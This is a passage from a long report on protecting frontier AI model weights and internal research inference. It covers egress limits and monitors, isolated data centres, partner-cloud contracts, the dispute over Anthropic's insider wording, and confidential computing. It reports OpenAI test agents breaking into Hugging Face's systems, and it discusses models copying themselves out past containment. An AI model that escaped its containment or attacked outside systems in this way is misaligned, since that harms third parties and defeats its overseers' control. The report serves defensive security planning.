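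Peaks in demand cause a similar problem. If the limit must also cover a peak of 90,000 agents, the 77 days fall to 26. A laboratory could instead set the limit for average demand and let answers queue at busy times. That would annoy researchers, but unused channel capacity costs little, while idle chips are expensive.

Reinforcement learning may use more of the channel than the research agents do. In the earlier example, 44,000 chips each generated attempts at 100 tokens per second. Sending out all that text would take 8.8 MB/s. Keeping nine-tenths of it inside would cut that to 0.88 MB/s, still almost three times what the 30,000 agents need. Coding tasks also require running the model's programs to see whether they work. The draft advises placing systems with heavy traffic inside the enclave, but it also bars untested code from the enclave. A laboratory could use a signed program to score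 mathematical answers inside, but it is harder to see how it could run millions of newly written programs there.

If the reasoning stays inside, the systems that monitor it must be inside too. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described monitors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. According to OpenAI, this takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. If 30,000 agents need 15,000 chips, as in the middle case of the capacity table, monitoring adds about 3,000 chips to the enclave. The site can probably supply them. It would also need a procedure for people to read the reasoning when a monitor raises an alarm, without opening a second, wider channel.

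### RAND's data centre with fixed software

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a stricter kind of site, for running finished models only. These purpose-built facilities would operate at Security Level 5 and protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send in. RAND divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction.

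A typical data diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a light sensor at the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow. A serving site needs at least one path for incoming requests and another for outgoing answers. An attacker who sends something harmful through the inbound diode gets no reply through it, not even confirmation that the message arrived. A diode does not limit how much data travels in the permitted direction, so a site that sends its answers out through one must still limit the outbound rate.

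RAND also wants formal verification of the most sensitive components and of the rules the separate parts use to exchange messages. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every case, not just the tested ones. It is expensive, so RAND keeps the system small and includes only the features it needs. The proof covers only what is in the specification, so if the specification leaves out the chip's radio emissions, for instance, a proven design can still leak through them.

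RAND says that such facilities can be built today with proven technologies, whereas its 2024 report concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. The two conclusions are easier to reconcile given that a site that only runs finished models is much simpler than a laboratory that trains them. RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so its confidence seems to rest on the individual technologies rather than on a working site.

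RAND considers facilities of this design unsuitable for general use because they have few outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. It does not list a laboratory's internal research, although a pilot could include some of it.

The fixed software is probably the greatest obstacle for a laboratory. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic's staff worked with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, the unreleased Model 2 and Opus 5.5, a new strong model about every two months. If a new model has the same architecture, the serving program can often load its weights as data, with no change to the software. A new architecture requires changing the program and redoing any proof about the changed parts.

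Engineers also keep making serving software faster, so a site that froze its software for a year would serve fewer agents per chip than it could. For a research effort that doubles its use every few months, that lost capacity could matter more than the cost of the building. Reinforcement learning is even less suited to a frozen site, since it changes the weights continually and needs new training code for new methods.

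It seems possible to compromise by fixing and formally verifying only the parts that guard the boundary, such as the diodes, the egress limit and the program that checks signatures. The laboratory could then update the serving software behind them under the SL5 draft's rules for testing and signing. A faulty update could still spoil the model's answers, but it couldn't widen the channel. RAND's use of formal methods mainly for high-assurance components lends some support to this approach. The laboratory would give up some of the assurance of RAND's design in return for a site its researchers would be willing to use.

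### What OpenAI cut off in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best public evidence of what happens when a laboratory isolates research systems that were not designed to be isolated. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, both of which research agents need to be of much use.

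OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes. The company required stronger isolation for model-written programs and separated riskier workloads from the internet. It designed the controls so that an intruder who broke into one workload or supporting service could not reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent privileges.

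OpenAI said this work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure for the total cost. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its strongest upcoming model, were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Part of the delay was not due to isolation, but happened because OpenAI wanted to collect more evidence about the models' behaviour.

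Even so, these events support the SL5 Task Force's case for starting early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that laboratories can't add such protections on short notice, and want them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI needed weeks to make a much smaller change, even though it had strong reasons to hurry.

After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most advanced models, this time for 11 days. It resumed frontier training and inference on 1 October. Later that month, it announced that it would train its frontier models without access to the live internet until it considered its safeguards adequate.

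ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI built an "offline world" from saved and indexed web pages, where agents can search, browse and use applications. Their web browsers and coding environments have no connection to the real internet, and they can communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI says that training and most testing do not need the internet.

This is encouraging for the SL5 design, which depends on agents being able to work offline. But OpenAI chooses its training tasks in advance and can make sure the collection has the right pages. A research agent with a new question may need a page that nobody saved, such as yesterday's paper or the manual for an unfamiliar tool. Missing pages would probably matter little for machine-learning experiments, which rely mostly on the laboratory's own code and results, but they could matter more for other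 work.

OpenAI's perimeter also has openings that the SL5 draft would not allow. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that after the July incident the company had kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, and OpenAI has since patched them and tightened the restrictions. According to *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* ("The protections were not enough either"), from the Israeli news site ynet, OpenAI says it can't disconnect the infrastructure completely because it needs outside connections to run and supervise experiments.

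This is probably not true for every laboratory. A company could run its own logging and authentication systems inside the closed network, as the SL5 draft would require. It would have to build or buy versions that work without the supplier's servers, move every workload to them and maintain them itself. OpenAI's statement is better evidence about its current systems than about what a purpose-built site could do.

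The September incident also shows how slowly people can react. As ynet reported, the monitoring system raised an alarm after about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it about three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff were unsure whether they had to end the experiment. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. Nothing in ynet's report suggests that the weights were in danger. But in two and a half hours at 3 megabytes per second, a thief could take 27 gigabytes, just over 1% of a 2-terabyte model. At 100 gigabits per second, the thief could copy the whole model more than fifty times in the same period.

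It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's internal inference runs behind the new perimeter. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed research and internal deployment as separate stages. The research heading is about containing models in sandboxes, while the internal deployment heading is about testing alignment and closely monitoring behaviour. The network rules for employees' everyday use of the strongest model may therefore differ from those for the research clusters.

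Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It built the isolated prototype of its main workflows and, according to ynet, ended live internet access in all its internal tests. Neither company has announced a hardware egress limit like the one in the SL5 draft, or a rule keeping all weights for internal use in one facility.

### Containing a model and guarding its weights

OpenAI isolated its clusters to stop its own models from acting on the outside world. A laboratory that fears theft wants to stop outsiders and dishonest employees from taking the model. A closed network helps with both, because a spy and a model trying to copy itself to another computer would have to get the weights through the same egress limit. Thiergart and colleagues say that the defences against states and against misaligned models overlap substantially, although their first version includes no measures specifically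 for misaligned models.

A thief needs to extract terabytes, but a model that wants to attack a website may need only a few hundred bytes to send a command. An egress limit of 0.3 MB/s would allow about 1,000 commands of 300 bytes each per second. To contain a model, the laboratory therefore has to control where messages can go, because a slow internet connection is almost as dangerous as a fast one. The egress limit still protects the weights, even when nobody knows where the data is going.

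Physical protections such as guards, escorts and interlocking doors can stop an employee with a hidden disk, but they do little against a program already running inside. A cluster with no internet connection can still be easy to steal from if a technician can remove a drive or an administrator can export the weights without a second person's approval.

OpenAI had also taken measures against espionage before the July incident. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had restricted which employees could see sensitive information, strengthened physical security in its data centres and required approval for connections from its computers to the internet. These measures did not stop its agents from reaching Hugging Face. The newer isolation is not evidence that the weights are safe from a state, because OpenAI's red-teaming agents tested only whether a model could get out,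 not whether a technician could leave with a copy.

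## Where do partner clouds serve frontier models, and on what security terms?

OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models mainly in buildings that other companies own or operate, so a technician who could leave with a copy of the weights often works for another company. The prices and durations of the largest contracts are fairly well known, but the clauses that would protect the weights are mostly secret. Anthropic has published a list of security controls that its partners must have, but not how it checks that they have them.

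### Renting machines and selling through a cloud

A laboratory can rent machines from a cloud company and run its model on them itself, for customers, researchers or both. It can also let the cloud company sell the model to the cloud company's customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that people can buy Claude through an existing account with any of the three companies. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

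The cloud company may also operate the copies it sells. According to the documentation for Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to AI models, Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs, and the provider cannot access them. As a result, the provider can't see customers' prompts, but it also can't monitor its own model there.

A cloud can also sell a model that runs elsewhere. When Microsoft began offering Claude in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure and Azure handled access and billing, according to Anthropic's documentation. A list of the clouds that sell a model is therefore weak evidence of where its weights are, and even weaker evidence of where the laboratory's researchers use it.

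### OpenAI's partners

OpenAI once relied almost entirely on Microsoft for computing. In an agreement announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's computing supplier. According to Microsoft's results for the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in commercial contracts that Microsoft had yet to fulfil.

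Oracle operates the Stargate site in Abilene and agreed in July 2025 to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI said at the time that it had begun early training and inference at Abilene for its frontier research. This is one of the few public statements that name a partner site where a laboratory does its research.

OpenAI added Amazon as a cloud provider in November 2025 under a seven-year, $38 billion contract that covers both serving ChatGPT and training new models. In February 2026 the two companies extended the contract by $100 billion over eight years, and the extension includes 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI has also rented from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

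In September 2026 OpenAI said customers would be able to use GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model, through Azure and Bedrock as well as directly from OpenAI. If Bedrock handles Astra as its documentation describes, Amazon's staff run copies of the model in accounts that OpenAI cannot enter.

### Anthropic's partners

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the companies deliver it.

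Several other companies will also supply Anthropic with computing. finanzen.at's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1 Shows $895 Billion in Spending Commitments* (2026) puts the payments to SpaceXAI at up to $120.5 billion. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, according to an earlier draft of the filing, Anthropic agreed to rent Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* reports a lease with TeraWulf, a data-centre company.

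| Company | Commitment | Until | Publicly known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Supplies TPUs and sells Claude |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Supplies machines for training and running Claude, and sells it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Not reported | Supplies Azure capacity and sells Claude |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Rents out capacity, including at Colossus 2 |
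| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | 2033 and 2034 | Rent out Nvidia chips |
| TeraWulf | $19 billion | Not reported | Leases data-centre space in Kentucky |

The three large clouds make up only 31% of Anthropic's contractual obligations, according to Mint. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that the total had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the prospectus excludes from the total another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments, because those contracts have no fixed amount.

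These sums are hard to convert into computing capacity. The prospectus gives no figure in gigawatts, but earlier announcements mentioned up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, up to 1 gigawatt from Microsoft and up to a million TPUs from Google. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, describes a supply network spanning three continents.

The network is growing fast. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion per month once SpaceXAI delivers additional capacity, starting in December. That is roughly two and a half times the rate agreed in May.

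Anthropic's limits on which customers can use its strongest models do not necessarily keep those models off partners' machines. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations, and Observer describes the two as variants of the same underlying model. A thief who copied Fable's weights from a partner's data centre might therefore get most of what makes Mythos valuable, and could try to remove any restrictions trained into Fable.

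### Laboratories with their own large sites

Google trains and serves its Gemini models on its own TPUs in its own data centres. SpaceXAI trains and runs Grok at the Colossus sites. Meta builds very large data centres but also rents from CoreWeave under a contract worth up to $14.2 billion. At their own sites, these laboratories don't have to negotiate security with another company, but they still have to trust many people. Google, for example, has thousands of employees and contractors working in its many data centres.

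Google and SpaceXAI host Anthropic's weights on their machines while also developing competing models, and their engineers would know how to use a copy. The prospectus calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. That warning concerns business information, and there is no public evidence that any of these companies has tried to take the weights. Doing so would risk criminal charges and the loss of one of their largest customers.

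### Where Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers are served

The machines that serve each laboratory's own researchers are not publicly known. Anthropic has called Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". Mint reports that Amazon built its data centre in Indiana exclusively for Anthropic. The Indiana site is therefore a natural place for internal inference, but neither fact proves that the research agents run there.

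Anthropic's description of its computing as one shared resource, however, suggests that its internal copies may not be kept at one site. If it sends each job to whichever chips are free, those copies could be at several partners' sites on the same day. But the description comes from a document for investors, and a company can manage its computing budget as one pool while confining its most sensitive models to certain buildings. Tom's Hardware also found no breakdown by chip type in the prospectus.

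The Abilene statement is from 2025, and OpenAI has since rebuilt its research clusters after the July incident. It has not said which partners host the new, isolated environments. Outsiders can therefore tell that both laboratories use partner sites for research, but not how many of those sites hold an internal-only model.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and research

Microsoft has contractual rights to OpenAI's technology that Amazon and Google are not known to have to Anthropic's. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI develops after it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods for developing models and systems, last until 2030 or until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes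 first.

The most important part for internal inference is the definition of research, in which the companies include models intended only for internal use. They exclude model weights, architecture and the code for running models, and Microsoft keeps its separate rights to those. The published summary does not explain how the two rules combine for the weights of an internal-only model, so it is unclear when Microsoft's rights to them would end.

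A company can have the right to use a model without holding a copy of it. OpenAI and Microsoft have not said whether Microsoft receives the weights of every new model, or how it would have to store them. If Microsoft does receive them, it would have a second copy of OpenAI's strongest model even if OpenAI kept its own copy in a single sealed building. A laboratory that wants a sealed site should therefore settle its partners' intellectual property rights before building it.

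Microsoft may also pursue AGI on its own or with others. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before the panel has verified AGI, the agreement caps the computing it can use at a level well above what leading models needed in 2025.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence for models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, whereas previously other companies could sell access to its models through their clouds only in limited cases. It is unclear whether the research rights changed. The end of exclusivity gave OpenAI more customers and bargaining power, but also made it easier for more companies to end up with copies of the same model.

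Anthropic's partners have invested in the company but have less formal control than their size might suggest. Mint expects Google to own about 13% of Anthropic after the public offering. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares, held mainly by strategic partners, that has no votes except where the law requires them.

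Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Such targets could make Anthropic less willing to take models off sale or keep them out of certain data centres, even though they aren't formally about security.

### What the purchase commitments force

The minimum payments make it costly to leave a partner's cloud. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80% of the spending in an earlier draft could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use. If Anthropic moved its internal work to a new site of its own, it would have to pay for both that site and the cloud capacity it no longer needed.

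Anthropic could fill the unused capacity with customers, though probably not immediately. Spread evenly over their terms, the Amazon and Google minimums come to very roughly $28 billion per year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending just under $5 billion per year on serving paying customers. That spending would have to grow about sixfold to use up the two minimums, which would take around two years at the past year's growth rate. The cloud companies will take time to deliver the capacity anyway.

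The prospectus also says that customers want more than Anthropic can supply. So if demand holds up, the commitments don't seem to force Anthropic to run internal inference on partner clouds for long. They do require it to find some large use for those clouds, and research is an obvious candidate whenever customer demand falls short.

The money a laboratory commits to a partner can also pay for better security. Much of the capacity has not been built yet, so the laboratory could ask the partner to build some of it to a stricter standard. A site that serves only one laboratory, like Amazon's in Indiana, is the easiest to adapt because no other customer would be inconvenienced.

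Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it might eventually have to restrict its weights to networks with no outside connection. That need could easily arise before its contract with Amazon ends in 2036. Corey Quinn, an economist who specialises in cloud costs, told CNBC that the companies would almost certainly renegotiate long before then, according to Mint. That would give Anthropic a chance to add security terms, if it still has enough bargaining power.

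### Anthropic's policy on third-party environments

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out the protections that the company's models needed as they became more capable. Its security standard addressed partners in one sentence, which required Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". The policy also required an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts for consistency with it.

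The sentence does not let Anthropic apply a lower standard at a partner's site, but it asks for documentation, not for a particular design. Anthropic could meet it by showing that a partner's different safeguards are just as strong. Its report of May 2025 lists the safeguards that partners must have:

- multi-factor authentication, role-based access and approval before anyone deploys a model
- code review by more than one person and checks that nobody has altered the software
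- logical separation, which means that software keeps each customer's data apart even on shared equipment
- protections against insiders, audit logs and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in

The list does not include a limit on outgoing data or guards and escorts in the data centre, which matter a great deal for a machine with the weights in memory. Anthropic may require them in its contracts, but it has not said so.

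The standard is not meant to protect against states that specifically target Anthropic, or against insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights. Critics dispute whether Anthropic meets even this standard at its partners' sites.

Version 2.2 required stronger security for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, including at least protection against theft by states. Anthropic now says it may soon see such an acceleration, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, so the 2025 requirement is not a reliable guide to what it requires of its partners today. It still has the stated goal of protecting the weights against most attackers.

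### What a certificate tests

Cloud customers rarely inspect their provider's data centres and usually rely on certificates and reports from outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI also use these for their own security. Anthropic listed SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2 in May 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, along with standards for cloud security and privacy.

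For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's description of its system and the controls the company uses to meet a set of general criteria. In a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. ISO 27001 certification covers how an organisation manages its security. The organisation has to assess its risks, choose measures, and show that it follows and improves them. ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI, and CSA STAR applies a list of controls specific to cloud services.

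Auditors mostly check samples of records. Suppose technicians entered a server hall 2,000 times in a year and the auditor checks 25 of those entries for proper approval. If one entry was improper, the auditor has a 1.25% chance of picking it. Sampling is good at finding a company that routinely ignores its own rules, but a foreign intelligence service needs only one entry and would try to make it look normal.

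A laboratory's SOC 2 report can leave out the most important building, its cloud provider's data center, by excluding the provider's controls and referring the reader to the provider's own report. Neither auditor then has to check whether the two sets of controls together would protect a two-terabyte model from the provider's staff.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. The foundation, an American think tank, concluded that the standards remain a sound basis but that their authors did not design them for AI training. It found several gaps that also matter for serving:

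- Ordinary defences inspect traffic at the edge of a data centre, but in an AI cluster most traffic flows between the accelerators, where there is often no point at which to inspect it.
- Small management computers let administrators restart servers and change their firmware remotely. An attacker who controls this management network could spread across a whole cluster.
- The standards do not adequately cover checkpoints, the saved copies from which a training run can restart, although each is a portable copy of the model.
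- Few of them ask for protection against the faint emissions from computers, except for classified work.

The foundation looked only at training sites with a single owner and a single user. It expects other forms of ownership, and uses such as inference, to complicate matters further. At a partner cloud, for instance, the partner normally owns the management network, so the laboratory may be unable to secure it. As a first step, the foundation recommends applying NIST's strictest general set of controls, adding rules for AI clusters, and treating the management network as one of the site's most sensitive systems.

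### Promises, remedies and barriers

In a cloud contract, the partner can promise that its staff will not copy the weights, and the laboratory can gain a legal remedy if they do. But preventing the copying requires a technical barrier, such as a machine from which administrators cannot extract the weights.

A laboratory would want the right to inspect a partner's buildings, test its defences and read its access logs, to check that the partner keeps its promises. The published summaries of the large deals do not mention such rights. Large cloud companies usually offer customers their audit reports instead, partly because thousands of customers cannot all inspect the same site. A customer that spends $110 billion could probably negotiate more than that, especially at a site that nobody else uses.

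A laboratory can seek a legal remedy only if it finds out about the theft. Standard cloud terms generally require providers to tell customers about a breach of their data, but the deadlines in the laboratories' own contracts are not public. The law mostly places duties on the laboratory. California requires developers of frontier models to report certain critical incidents within 15 days, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. The European Union's code of practice for AI models asks for a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including theft of weights. A laboratory has to know about a breach to report it, and if the theft happened in a partner's building, the partner may be the only one with the evidence.

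If a foreign state stole a model, money would repair little of the damage, because no court could make that state delete its copy. Amazon's standard customer agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If Anthropic's contract had the same limit, it would be about $11 billion in a year when Anthropic paid its average annual minimum. That might cover a large part of the cost of training a new model.

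Anthropic's list of safeguards for partners includes technical barriers, such as multi-factor authentication and checks on software, that can stop an outsider who has stolen an employee's password. But the partner operates most of these safeguards, and its most trusted administrators can usually change them or switch them off. Against those administrators, the safeguards amount only to a promise by the partner, unless the hardware itself can keep the weights from them.

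## Could a cloud partner's own people take the weights, and can hardware stop them?

A cloud company's staff could probably extract a model's weights from an ordinary server if their employer let them work on it undisturbed. Confidential computing, which isolates data in use from the machine's operator, can lock out an administrator who has only a login, but the companies that sell the hardware do not promise it will stop someone who can open the machine. Anthropic and one of its critics argued about this risk in the autumn of 2025, and much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's position comes from that argument.

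### The argument that Anthropic broke its promise

The critic was habryka, who writes on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. He sent Anthropic a draft of his argument and published it a month or two later, in November 2025, as *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.) He started from the idea that a laboratory's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them.

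habryka first set out what Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 of its policy, which named the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. These included criminal hackers, terrorists, Anthropic's own employees and "corporate espionage teams". The policy excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. He thought Amazon, Google and Microsoft were very unlikely to be among those ten, because they would not need a new kind of attack to enter their own buildings, and because a list of every organisation with their hacking ability would be much longer than ten.

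Next, he argued that the weights are in these companies' data centres, because customers can use Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions. This is well supported for Amazon, whose Bedrock documentation describes copies of the providers' software in accounts that Amazon runs. His inference was weaker for Microsoft, because the model behind its service then ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Microsoft's partnership with Anthropic, announced the day he published, committed Anthropic to buying a great deal of Azure capacity, but that does not show that the weights were already in Microsoft's data centres. In a postscript, habryka suspected that Microsoft's security was worse than its rivals' and had exposed Claude to many more attackers, though he said he was really not confident of this.

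The discussion then turned to physical access to the machines. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered the theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access and could alter the access logs or have a new copy of the model start up on a machine of its choosing. habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or logs that the partner couldn't alter. Even with cameras, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that they were pointing at the right machines.

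Finally, he argued that a competent team with this access could extract the weights without much difficulty. He cited a paper Anthropic had co-published on preventing such theft, and noted that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres. That is reasonable evidence about ordinary data centres, but it doesn't show what Anthropic had arranged with its partners. A company might publish such a paper because its partners fall short, or because it has already persuaded them to do better.

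habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He did not think that hosting the weights this way was especially reckless. His complaint was that the company had promised something it was not doing, and he wanted other people to know how little the policy could be relied on.

### The dispute over who is an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including partner clouds. He said it had made no exceptions and that he could not discuss specific partnerships. habryka asked whether this meant no partner could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. According to habryka, Clinton answered briefly that a change to the policy in May 2025 addressed the concern.

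In another reply, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic (named only as "Holden" in the thread) wrote that habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope because of the same change, which Anthropic had called a minor revision to a footnote. Previously, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. Anthropic made the change about a week before it first activated the ASL-3 standard, and critics accused it of lowering its security requirements at the last minute.

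A technician at Amazon may well have access to systems that process the weights, but Anthropic's policy did not say whether "insiders" include other companies' employees. habryka argued that the word meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. If it also covered partners' staff, he wrote, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive without breaching its policy. He estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and the people he had asked expected it to exclude 50 to 100.

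Karnofsky thought the broad reading was natural, and cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against, no matter who employs them, and that Anthropic has its own reasons to keep their number small. He doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights.

Karnofsky replied that he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with permission to read the weights, not just access to a machine that holds them. He did not know why the policy was worded differently. On his reading, a data-centre technician without that permission is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic had promised to stop him after all, and Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he did not know all the details of how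 it had checked its partners' controls. habryka thought such strong protection was unlikely. By the end, they mostly disagreed about how hard it is for someone with physical access to a machine, but no permission to read the weights on it, to extract them.

habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy covered partners' environments in a separate sentence and did not exempt partners when it listed corporate espionage teams. But Karnofsky's reading is possible, because the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their employer. habryka proposed three fixes, in order of preference: explicitly exempting major cloud providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it.

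Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy, but also that the dispute had made him doubt that such specific detail was a good idea, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will reduce risk most. Anthropic's later policy went in that direction. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 in February, adding measures it said would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, includes recommendations for the whole industry and rules for outside reviewers, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix.

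Compliance in 2025 is therefore mostly a historical question. The risk is still unsettled, and an outside reviewer with access to the partners' contracts could do more to settle it than further debate over what "insider" means.

### Whether a partner would try

Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He also thought their executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. habryka put the chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of such a theft at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He made clear that these were guesses. If the risk stayed at 6% per year, the chance of at least one attempt over the ten years to the end of Anthropic's contract with Amazon would be about 46%.

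In an exchange on Twitter, habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model and that stealing Claude's weights would raise its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it would pay unless the scandal cost Microsoft more than about 30% of its value, and with a 50% chance, the break-even loss would be 6%.

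The other participant called this absurd, because the theft would be a crime and executives would go to prison. habryka compared it to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which a large company committed fraud that cost it enormously. The scandal shows that large companies sometimes do such things, but it is little evidence of how often. Executives would also personally risk prison while the gains went mainly to shareholders, so a theft that looks profitable for the company could still be a terrible risk for the person ordering it.

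The scenario also leaves out a theft that may be more likely, in which a foreign state bribes or threatens a technician without help from the partner's executives, who would have every reason to stop it. One technician can do much less than a team that controls the logs and the guards, but the state can provide expertise and equipment. ASL-3 did not cover this threat on any reading, because the policy excluded states that target Anthropic.

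Theft by a cloud partner's own people matters more for internal research agents. Karnofsky said that, for the models of 2025, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and that theft by a partner might add more risk as models become more capable. Anthropic now says that AI may soon dramatically accelerate its progress. Karnofsky's reason for setting the threat aside is therefore weaker for a model that does much of the lab's research.

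### How confidential inference works

The paper habryka cited was *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a company that studies the security of AI systems. It describes how a laboratory could run its model on a partner's machines without letting the partner read the weights. The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware whose memory even the server's operating system cannot read. The hardware also disables the debugging tools engineers normally use to look inside a running program.

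A typical system works as follows:

1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and the description of the model's architecture. It can then keep the encrypted files in the partner's ordinary storage.
2. The partner's server starts a serving program inside the protected environment. The program contains no secrets of its own.
3. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program and of the software that started it. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that an attacker shouldn't be able to copy. This signed statement is called an attestation, and it includes a new public key for the session.
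4. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version that the laboratory approved. If they match, the service uses the session's public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so that only the protected program can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads the model and answers requests through a single predefined channel.

If a partner's engineer changes the program to copy out the weights, its fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key. If he copies the files from storage, he gets only encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the protected environment, including the server's operating system, the network and the storage. Against an administrator with a stolen or misused login, these protections are much better than a contract that forbids access.

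A laboratory can use the same method to hide the text that goes into and out of the model. This would be worth doing for internal inference, because researchers' questions and the agents' answers reveal how the laboratory builds its models. However, a system can protect the weights and still leave the text readable to the partner.

The model runs mainly on accelerators, so the protection has to extend to them. Some accelerators can decrypt data themselves and keep it in their own protected memory. In the best version of this design, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the server's main processor passes along data it can't read. In another version, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own protected environment and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the laboratory has to trust two protected environments.

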